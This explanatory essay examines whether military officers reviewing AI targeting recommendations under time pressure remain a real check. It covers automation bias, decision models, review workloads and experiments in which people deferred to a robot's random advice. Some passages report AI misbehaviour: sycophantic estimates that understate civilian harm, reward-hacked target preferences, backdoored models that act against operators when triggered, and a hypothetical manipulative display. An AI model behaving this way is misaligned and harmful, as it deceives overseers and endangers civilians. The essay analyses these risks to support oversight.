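# AI influence on human decisions under time pressure, and whether a military operator can remain a real check

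## The human who approves a machine's recommendation

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action, which a person then accepts or rejects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) names the United States (with its Maven Smart System), Israel (with Lavender, which searches records for suspected combatants) and Ukraine among the countries that have used such software in war. The arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, because a person must approve the machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Its safety depends on that person catching the machine's mistakes, often with very little time and with the recommendation already on the screen.

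In a hypothetical case, an army captain at a headquarters is watching drone video at dusk. The software draws a box round a truck on a country road, labels it "rocket launcher, 91%", estimates that no civilians are nearby and recommends a strike. The truck will reach a village in forty seconds. The captain can press accept or reject, but she has only a grainy picture of the truck and doesn't know how the software arrived at 91%.

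### What the software does, and where

Decision-support software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what may happen next, such as enemy troop movements, or prescribe an action, such as attacking a particular target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these functions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The captain's screen describes the situation and prescribes an action.

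Blanchard and Bruun condense the targeting process into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; units find and strike the targets; analysts assess the result. Software is already used in every phase except goal-setting, where they think its use is still mostly an aspiration. While staff draw up lists, a program may nominate a man because his daily movements resemble those of other suspects. During the mission, another program may track him or suggest a weapon. So the captain may be approving a strike on a vehicle that different software put on a list a week earlier, and that a different officer approved under just as much time pressure.

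*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a targeting decision that starts unhurried and becomes urgent. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every decision in this scenario, but they choose from options that the software generated.

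Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People decide beforehand what types of target it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular truck. With decision support, a person decides whether to attack that particular truck. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* treats this as true by definition, since the software may propose a person as a target but a human operator has the last word. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher will attack it, whereas the same mistake by the captain's software has no effect unless she believes it and acts.

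The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon is less firm in practice. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same machine can therefore fall on either side of the line depending on a setting. Habit can have the same effect, since if a captain accepts every recommendation, a decision-support system becomes in effect an autonomous weapon that fires after a forty-second delay. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* argues that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can reduce or eliminate the human role in a decision, contrary to the common view that these tools merely assist.

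### Deference, persuasion and manipulation

A recommendation can change the captain's mind in several ways, which need different defences. The simplest is deference. She sees a label and "91%" and takes the matter as settled, though nobody has given her an argument.

Persuasion changes a judgement by argument, evidence or appeal that the person can see and weigh. Suppose the software adds that the truck matches a known launcher in length and left a known depot an hour ago. The captain can look at the truck, doubt the depot report, and decide how much the two facts prove. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), calls this rational persuasion, because it uses "persuasion" alone for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. On the study's account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when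 the person examines it.

Manipulation works through hidden aims, deception, or the exploitation of emotion or haste. The screen might show the truck forty seconds from the village when it is four minutes away, or leave out a frame in which children climb into the back. Akbulut and colleagues say these methods all bypass or weaken a person's capacity to reason. They count deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, as a special case. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly removes options, and from nudging, which rearranges them (a large green "accept" button beside a small grey "reject"). They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If a false countdown hurries the captain into hitting a real launcher, the outcome is good, but the process is still harmful because she has not judged the case.

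These boundaries are hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An accurate countdown in flashing red gives the captain a fact she needs but also rattles her, so it isn't obvious how to classify it. The distinction is still worth keeping because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. Advising the captain to read the software's reasons carefully is sensible if the reasons are honest, but if they were written to mislead her, careful reading may only make them more persuasive.

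### Why an output may be wrong

Most wrong outputs are presumably accidental, caused by old data, poor light, or a type of vehicle that rarely appeared in the training data. An officer with experience of the system might learn when such errors are more common and be more wary of its outputs at dusk, for example.

Training can also produce a system that optimises for something other than the truth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe sycophancy, in which outputs match what operators hope to read, for example a low estimate of civilian deaths because a high one would hinder the mission. They also describe a system that learns to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over important ones, because its trainers unintentionally rewarded that. Sycophantic errors weaken the human check because they match what the captain is already inclined to believe, so her agreement is very weak evidence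 that the system is right.

An adversary may have tampered with the data, either by feeding false signals to the sensors during operations or by corrupting the training data long before. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model could behave normally in tests but act against its operators' intentions when a particular trigger appears. A good test record would not rule this out. They say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced AI models and that military systems could plausibly suffer them, which is a weaker claim than saying they have happened in combat.

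The source of an error does not determine how it is presented to the captain. Tampered data can produce a bare label, to which she defers, an accidental error can come with a fluent and convincing explanation, and the screen may show 91% in every case.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the captain approves the strike and the truck is a milk tanker. An omission error is failing to act because the software raised no alert, as when a real launcher drives past undetected and the captain does nothing. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an automated recommendation that deserved to be followed, or trusting it less than equally good advice from a human. A captain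 who dismisses a correct warning because the software mistook a tractor for a tank yesterday may let the launcher fire.

Calibrated trust, which lies between the two, is reliance that matches how often the system is right. It is a reasonable aim for training, but it is not enough to make someone a check. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A captain who accepts all of them makes ten errors. Another captain knows that the system fails one time in ten, so she rejects ten recommendations, but she can't tell good from bad and picks them at random. Her reliance matches the system's accuracy, but on average she stops one bad strike and nine good ones. The other nine bad strikes go through, so she makes eighteen errors, eight more than the captain who accepted everything.

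The officer cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats this ability as central to "appropriate reliance", which requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The review also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An officer may distrust a system and still use it because she has nothing else.

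### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments, a participant gives a first answer, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are categories (friend or enemy, strike or hold), researchers report the switching rate, the share of first answers that people change after receiving advice. The rate depends on which answers are counted. If the captain classifies 100 aircraft, the software disagrees with her on 40, and she changes 10 answers, her switching rate is 10%. Some researchers count only the disagreements, as Raees and Papangelis do in their definition of the "switch fraction", and would report 25%.

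Researchers also can't judge from a switching rate whether participants were wise to switch, because that depends on who was right. Kahn and colleagues sort the cases in which an AI contradicted a participant's first answer into four outcomes. Following wrong advice counts as automation bias, and rejecting right advice counts as algorithm aversion. The other two outcomes, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, count as successes. They apply this scheme only to the easier images, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer. This restriction is fair, but it excludes the unclear cases in which a real operator most needs help.

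Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the captain thinks there are 4 people in a building, the software estimates 12, and she settles on 6. She moved 2 of the 8 between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the software's estimate is 2/8, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 4 and 1 if she had adopted 12. The formula doesn't include the true number of people, so a high weight is neither good nor bad in itself.

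People tend to adjust their estimates too little when given numerical advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards one described neutrally and 48% towards one who sounded good. Bailey and colleagues take 50% as a rational figure when the two estimates are independent and the adviser means well, because the average of two such estimates usually beats either one. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 participants gave advice less than half the weight even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. These findings give some reason to doubt that people accept whatever a screen shows, but they come from tasks such as guessing the distance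 between two cities, and much of the advice came from people.

Average reliance on advice can also hide how a person uses it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean weight of 0.3 might describe someone who always moves about a third of the way toward the advice, or someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Steady averaging was the most common pattern in their experiment, which used a machine adviser. A captain deciding on a strike can't average, because she must either approve it or not.

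A more basic problem with applying these measures to the captain is that she never gives a first answer. The box and the label are on her screen when she first sees the truck, so there is no earlier judgement from which to measure a change. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 used lay people or paid online participants. Committing to an answer first probably also makes people think harder than they otherwise would, and if so these experiments understate deference.

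### What a real check requires

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and adds that sometimes the person should keep out of the way. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot is told to keep hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than even an elite pilot and a correction makes a crash more likely. The example doesn't carry over easily to the captain. A catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and the navy can count how often the computer fails. Trucks at dusk vary, and some belong to an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors.

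Writers on the use of force use the term "meaningful human control" for the standard that a person must have the information, time and authority to make a real decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which deals with AI systems in general, lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the outcome, knowledge of what is going wrong and what would prevent it, control over one's own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. In practice, these standards mean that the captain needs five things at once to be a check.

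The operator needs information that did not pass through the software that made the recommendation, such as a report from a soldier who can see the road or data from a second sensor. The raw drone video is better than nothing, but if someone has tampered with the drone's signal, it will mislead both her and the software.

The operator needs time to use that information. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish scarcity of time inherent in the situation from scarcity that an organisation induces. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and no one can change that. A commander who expects officers to approve targets as fast as software produces them has created the shortage and could end it. Even when the scarcity is inherent, faster software may not help much, because checking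 its warning may use up the time it saved.

A competent operator knows the system's weak spots as well as what a launcher looks like. An operator has authority if rejecting a recommendation stops the strike. The European Data Protection Supervisor requires both in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. It would regard oversight by anyone else as a formality. An operator with formal authority may still be unable to intervene in the moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats feasibility as a separate question that depends on how much effort an intervention takes and how urgent the situation is.

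Finally, she must be able to refuse without penalty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists willingness among the things an overseer needs, and Amoroso and colleagues explain why a capable officer may lack it. If she overrides the software and the launcher then fires on her own side, the blame is hers. If she accepts and the truck turns out to be a milk tanker, she can point to the system's 91% rating. She may still be blamed, though. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when the technology fails. An officer who expects blame only for refusing has a reason to press accept, no matter how much time and information she has, whereas expecting blame either way would at least give her a reason to look hard at the truck.

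## What theory predicts about a hurried reviewer

### When deferring is rational

Pressing accept is often the right choice, even for an officer who cares only about identifying the truck correctly. Suppose that the captain identifies trucks correctly with probability p, that the software does so with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a truck is a launcher, the probability that the software is right is

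q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the software is right and the captain is wrong, and the bottom adds the chance that she is right and the software is wrong. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, they disagree on about 34 of every 100 trucks. The software is right on about 27 of those and the captain on about 7, so the software is right in 79% of disagreements. With q = 0.5, the figure drops to 30%, and she should keep her own answer. The fraction is above one half exactly when q is larger than p, so if these averages are all she knows, she should defer to any adviser more accurate than herself.

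Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues point out in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* that a person who always follows an automated adviser more accurate than she is may be using it optimally, yet researchers scoring an experiment will classify her as misusing it each time the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice, known as a commission error, is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the person could have told that this recommendation was worse than usual.

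The reviewer often does have a way to tell when she is more likely than the software to be right. The values of p and q that matter are the ones for the truck in front of her. If the software is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time at dusk, it is right in 39% of its dusk disagreements with her. If she has an unusually clear view, and is right 95% of the time on such views, the software is right in 32% of their disagreements, even at its full 90% accuracy.

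The share of trucks that are launchers also matters. Suppose that 1 truck in 20 is a launcher, and that the captain's 70% accuracy and the software's 90% hold for launchers and harmless trucks alike. When the software labels a truck a launcher and the captain thinks it harmless, the chance that it is a launcher is only about 17%, because harmless trucks are so much more common. The software is still right in 79% of all disagreements, mostly because it correctly labels harmless trucks that she mistakes for launchers. An officer who remembers only that the software is usually right when they differ would therefore approve a lot of bad strikes.

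### Choosing before the evidence is in

The formula takes p as given, but a deadline lowers it. Psychologists often describe quick two-way choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, write the process as

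dx = a dt + σ dW

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, a is the drift (the average pull towards the correct answer), and σ scales the random noise dW. The distance between the boundaries is the amount of evidence the person requires. A person in a hurry sets the boundaries closer together and so answers sooner, but noise is then more likely to carry x to the wrong boundary.

Reasonable evidence supports that description of haste. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* found narrower boundaries when experimenters stressed speed rather than accuracy. In *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, the same change of instructions narrowed the boundaries but did not change the drift rate, so the children took in evidence at the same rate but needed less of it to decide.

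Advice enters the simplest version of the model as a head start. The captain sees "rocket launcher, 91%" before she has looked properly at the truck, so x begins nearer the launcher boundary. With drift and noise both set to 1, the error formula in Srivastava and colleagues' paper reduces to

error rate = (e^(−2d) − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2s))

where s is the separation of the boundaries and d is the distance from the starting point to the wrong answer's boundary. The table applies it to a neutral start, to wrong advice that puts her 30% of the way from the wrong answer's boundary, and to correct advice that gives an equal head start in the other direction.

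| Evidence required | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation 2 (unhurried) | 12% errors | 4% errors | 29% errors |
| Separation 1 (hurried) | 27% errors | 13% errors | 48% errors |

Without advice, halving the separation between the decision boundaries cuts the reviewer's average decision time by about 70%, from 0.76 to 0.23 units, and slightly more than doubles her error rate. If she also receives wrong advice, she is right only slightly more than half the time.

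If the software is right nine times in ten, weighting the columns by that rate gives the unhurried captain an error rate of about 7%, lower than the 10% she would get by accepting everything. The hurried captain's error rate is about 16%, so she would do better to accept every recommendation unread, and an army would get fewer errors by removing her. These figures depend on the values chosen, but they show how a deadline alone can cause a useful reviewer to add more errors than she removes.

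The model's assumptions are fairly narrow, and they suit a glance at the screen much better than an investigation. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists four: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and the task is fast. Typical tasks are judging which of two patches is brighter or whether a string of letters is a word. A captain who reads a report, radios a soldier near the road and then returns to the video is making a decision with several stages. She may also demand less evidence as the countdown runs out, which would violate the assumption of constant parameters.

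The head start is also open to doubt. Strickland and colleagues had 24 people make 2,400 decisions each about whether two aircraft would pass too close together, with 8 seconds for each decision. On half the trials they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. Participants were correct on 94% of trials when the aid was right, compared with 89% on similar trials without it. When the aid was wrong, they were correct on 73%. In the researchers' evidence-accumulation model, the advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the contrary answer but did not by itself push people towards the recommended one, so they still had to take something from the display before responding. The scoring probably encouraged this, since the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice.

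A more reliable aid may have a different effect. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used the same kind of task and found that people treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of one that was right 95% of the time. *A race to belief* (2025) modelled people's preferences between AI and human informants and found that the starting point was almost neutral and the preferences appeared in the drift. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) found that people judging X-rays for fractures required more evidence, rather than deferring hastily, when they believed the advice came from an algorithm.

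Which account is right matters because they differ on how much extra time would help. Suppose the unhurried captain, who errs 29% of the time when the advice is wrong, doubles the evidence she requires. If the advice set her starting point 30% of the way from the wrong boundary to the right one, her error rate falls to about 9%. If it instead slowed her drift enough to produce the same 29%, the rate falls only to about 14%, because the advice keeps interfering for as long as she looks. Separately, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, measured average reliance on AI advice at 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

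### What a review removes, and what it costs

Officers review recommendations in large numbers. Suppose one officer reviews 1,000 recommendations from the software, of which 100 are wrong. She catches 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. She therefore approves 70 wrong recommendations and 810 right ones, so about 8% of the approved recommendations are wrong, compared with 10% before her review. She also rejects 90 right recommendations, three for every wrong one she stops. At 20 seconds per recommendation, the review takes about 5.6 hours.

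The review does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than three times as bad as a missed opportunity, and most people would surely accept that it is when civilians are likely to die. But the review is a much weaker check than "a human approves every strike" suggests. To cut the error rate from 10% to 5% while still rejecting 10% of the sound recommendations, the reviewer would have to catch about 57% of the wrong ones.

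More time per target should help, at a rising price. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checking picks up the obvious errors, while deeper checking means redoing the work independently, comparing it with outside sources or consulting an expert. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give this a mathematical form. The chance that an output still contains an undetected error after r hours of review is

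p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance without any review, p∞ is a floor that no amount of review can lower, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose the initial error rate is 10%, the floor is 4%, and each minute of work removes half of what is removable. One minute brings the rate to 7%, two minutes to 5.5% and three to 4.75%. Three minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations is 50 hours of work.

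In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, recommendations keep arriving during review, and waiting time grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. The factor is 1 when they are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Every extra minute on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep the queue moving will rationally let more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked and spend less effort even on the risky ones. Reviewers in the model are neither lazy nor biased, so an officer who looks careless may be responding sensibly to the number of targets she has been given.

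Bartolucci and Vivo had offices in mind, where an error that escapes review often returns as extra work for the same team. That gives the team a selfish reason to check. A mistaken strike does not come back to the captain's queue for correction, so this incentive is weaker in a headquarters, though her conscience and the threat of an inquiry may more than make up for it.

Theorists disagree about whether overload makes people check less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. However, *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a decision-maker with limited attention and finds that accurate machine input can lead her to exert more effort when she is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.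 One possible explanation is that a person with too much information to process may guess, whereas a good recommendation narrows the question enough to make checking worthwhile. The evidence from practice is also mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which tested people prescribing drugs with computer alerts, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased the errors that participants made by relying on the software.

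### When both rely on the same bad data

The captain and the software will often make the same mistake, although everything so far assumes that their mistakes are separate. If an old record lists a militant at a house he left last year, the software will nominate the house, and the captain who looks up the address will find the same record. She could then approve the strike even if she is careful, skilled and unhurried.

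If 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the earlier set of 1,000 come from faulty data that the reviewer also relies on, she catches none of those. She catches 30% of the other 40, which is 12. Of the recommendations she approves, 9.8% are now wrong, so 5.6 hours of work have barely lowered the error rate from the original 10%. If she caught all 40, the figure would still be about 7%. The 60 shared errors belong to the floor in Bartolucci and Vivo's formula. She can catch them only with information from another source.

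Shared data also makes her agreement with the software less informative. If their mistakes are independent, with the earlier accuracies of 70% for her and 90% for the software, the two are right about 95% of the time when they agree. If shared faults mislead both of them in 6 cases out of 100, while their overall accuracies stay the same and their other mistakes remain independent, that figure falls to about 90.5%, barely above the software's 90% on its own. In that case, a commander who hears that "the system and the officer both identified it as a launcher" learns almost nothing from the officer's agreement.

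Her disagreement is also weaker evidence that the software is wrong. In every 100 cases, the software now makes only 4 errors that she could notice, so when they disagree it is right about 89% of the time instead of 79%. If she knows this, she has more reason to defer, even though the software is no more accurate than before and the two of them together are more likely to miss a mistake.

### Why a good system's errors are hard to catch

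People may become worse at catching a system's mistakes as the system becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to suggest that, paradoxically, higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, though the finding is a bit narrower because it compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy. Part of the effect may be that occasional visible failures remind people to check the system.

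Rare errors could escape a reviewer in at least two ways. The first is that she may stop looking for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts written by another AI model against companies' financial statements and could look up one line at a time. It caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the lost accuracy came entirely from looking less. People have the same incentive to look less when they believe errors are rare, though they may not respond in the same way.

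She may also check a recommendation and fail to notice that it is wrong. In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that readers of mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases had them, but found those same cancers when half of cases did. It attributes this to people becoming more reluctant to report something they seldom encounter, which is usually sensible. Spotting a wrong recommendation isn't quite the same as spotting a tumour, but an officer who has seen 200 correct labels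 in a row has similar reason to assume that the next one is correct.

Checking also stops fewer bad recommendations per hour as the software becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, 5.6 hours of review stopped 30 bad recommendations, or one every 11 minutes. If the software were right 99% of the time and she worked exactly as before, she would stop 3 in the same 5.6 hours and reject 99 sound ones, which few commanders would tolerate for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate, and adds that even a motivated supervisor runs out of capacity. It also argues that handing the checking to another AI system does not remove the problem, because a person remains accountable and must then verify that system.

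Better software can let fewer errors through even if it makes the reviewer complacent, so complacency alone is no reason for armies to prefer worse software. If the reviewer of the 99% system becomes so complacent that she catches only one error in ten, nine bad recommendations in 1,000 get through, compared with 70 for the 90% system and a more alert reviewer. The improvement disappears only if the army also uses the better software to produce far more targets. With 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, 90 bad ones get through.

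### More targets, all of them lawful

Greater volume would be a worry even if the software and the reviewer never made a mistake. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, presents an argument he developed with fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany. The laws of war prohibit some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but they do not require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find or attack any more.

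Decision-support software weakens the limit on how many targets an army can find. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. If an army attacks them, destruction can rise enormously without a single violation of the law. The rule of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage expected from an attack, but thousands of attacks can each pass that test while the total harm keeps growing.

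A human in the loop does little about this. The captain's job is to judge whether the truck is a launcher and whether the strike is lawful, and she approves it if both are true. At 20 seconds each, she could clear a day's 50 targets in 17 minutes. Restraint used to come from slow intelligence work rather than from the captain, and a better-trained or less hurried captain would not replace it. Shereshevsky mentions one response, a stricter proportionality rule, such as a presumption that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. He concedes that this could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

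Shereshevsky says explicitly that the argument is theoretical. It is strongest where a shortage of targets was limiting an army's attacks. An army short of bombs or aircraft can't attack 50 more targets a day however quickly software finds them, and might use a longer list to choose the ones with the fewest civilians nearby. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether taking the software away would meaningfully reduce the destruction in an intense urban war between bitter enemies, or whether the army would still attack as widely as its human analysts could manage.

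## Experiments with civilians in simulated strike decisions

Two early experiments measured how often civilians change a friend-or-enemy judgement after hearing an adviser's opinion. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, paired people with a robot in a simulated drone war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people to identify military aircraft. The advice in both experiments followed a script, and no AI model examined the images, so the results describe how people behave and don't measure how accurate or persuasive current AI models are.

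### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook and colleagues told participants that their drone would fly to 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. Before the flights, participants saw photographs of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The instructions said that enemies left alive would harm civilians, so participants could not keep civilians safe by never firing.

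At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemy, and four with a tilde (~), meaning ally. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, which participants had to remember. They chose enemy or ally, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and heard the robot's opinion. They then chose again, rated their confidence again and, after a further comment from the robot, fired a missile or withdrew.

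The robot agreed with her on half of the trials and disagreed on the other half, regardless of who was right. She could not easily find this out. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but able to process such images, turned towards the pictures as if watching them, and agreed with her on the practice trial. Nobody told her whether her answers were correct.

The first experiment tested 135 university students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students switched their answer 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. They went against their first judgement about as often when deciding whether to fire (61.9% and 66.7%). When the robot agreed, both groups kept their answer at least 97% of the time. In both experiments, people were more likely to switch from "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, so the robot's disagreement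 was more likely to turn them against a strike than towards one. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

Participants were unsure at first, with an average confidence of about 55 in both experiments. Initial confidence was about 66 among those who resisted the robot and about 50 among those who gave in. The students who switched were no more confident afterwards, so many of them seem to have gone along with the robot without being convinced. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement was random and therefore gave no information. For an officer, this may matter as much as switching, because a worthless second opinion can make her readier to act on her original judgement.

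The robot's appearance made very little difference to how often participants switched. In the laboratory, some students sat with a life-sized humanoid and others saw a projection of it, with no detectable difference between the two groups. Online, participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 68.9% with a box-like machine that talked in the same way. For a third group, the same machine only displayed its verdict in a text box during the task, and participants switched in 65.1% of disagreements.

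The text-box result also makes social pressure an unlikely explanation for most of the switching. The talking robots thanked people for changing their minds and protested when they didn't, while the text box never reacted to their choices. Yet the switching rate was only about three percentage points lower with the text box.

### How much accuracy participants lost

UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reported that participants' accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot gave its advice to about 50% afterwards. Simple arithmetic gives a smaller loss. Suppose that 70 of 100 first answers are right, and that the robot agrees with 50 answers and disputes the other 50, with 35 right answers in each group. The answers it agrees with stay the same. If people switch on two-thirds of the disputed answers, about 12 of the 35 right ones remain and 10 of the 15 wrong ones become right, so about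 57 of the 100 final answers are right.

The difference arises because the paper's final accuracy figures cover only the trials on which the robot disagreed. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
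| Final answers correct, disagreements only | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| The same, if people gave up right and wrong answers equally often | 46% | 45% |
| Final answers correct, all trials | 63% | 53% |

Over all trials, the random advice lowered the students' scores by about 9 percentage points and the online participants' scores by about 12, which is still a serious loss. A person who followed the robot's advice every time would have scored 50%, and the online participants came close to that.

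When the robot disagreed with them, the students did better than the 46% in the table because they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Their results are consistent with abandoning about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, so they kept some ability to tell when the robot was correct.

Holbrook and colleagues report the same pattern in the online experiment, which should have put accuracy on disagreements above 45%, but they give 41.3%. For accuracy to fall that far from an initial 65%, people would have had to abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. They do not discuss the discrepancy. It doesn't affect the switching rate of 67.3%, but the online accuracy figure deserves less weight than the others.

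### Was it unreasonable to trust the robot?

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Following the robot was a mistake in hindsight, but it may have been reasonable, because deferring to a more accurate adviser usually makes sense and the online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. On a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), they rated its ability at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent switched more often. Participants gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

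The paper replies that the robot said it could be wrong and then disagreed half the time, so participants might have inferred that it was faulty. This was weak evidence of a fault. If a participant is right 70% of the time, a robot that is right 90% of the time will disagree with her on about 4 trials in 12, and has about a one in five chance of disagreeing on 6 or more. If she believes she is right only 55% of the time, she should expect the same robot to disagree on 5 or 6.

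The experiment therefore mostly measured how far people trust a machine they know almost nothing about. This is somewhat relevant to war, because an officer may receive new software before anyone has tested it on her part of the front. But the experiment is a poor guide to how she would treat a system she had watched fail for six months.

The experiment also cannot show that people followed the robot because it was a machine, since nobody received the same random advice from a human. That comparison matters because in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), an exercise with 62 military cadets, about half changed a moral judgement after advice, whether the adviser was a robot or a person.

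### What the photographs of victims can show

Every participant saw the photographs of civilians, so Holbrook and colleagues had no calmer group for comparison and can't tell whether strong emotion changes how much people defer. Their results count against the idea that people follow a machine only when they don't care about the answer. Participants said in questionnaires that they took the task seriously, and the students said the same in interviews. But the researchers dropped online participants who did not report taking the task seriously, which weakens the online evidence on this point.

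Taking a task seriously is also very different from fearing that one is about to kill a child. The students took part for course credit and the online participants for a flat $4.50, so they lost nothing by wrongly firing a missile. Holbrook and colleagues concede that the task was not particularly stressful and suggest using virtual reality to make later experiments more realistic.

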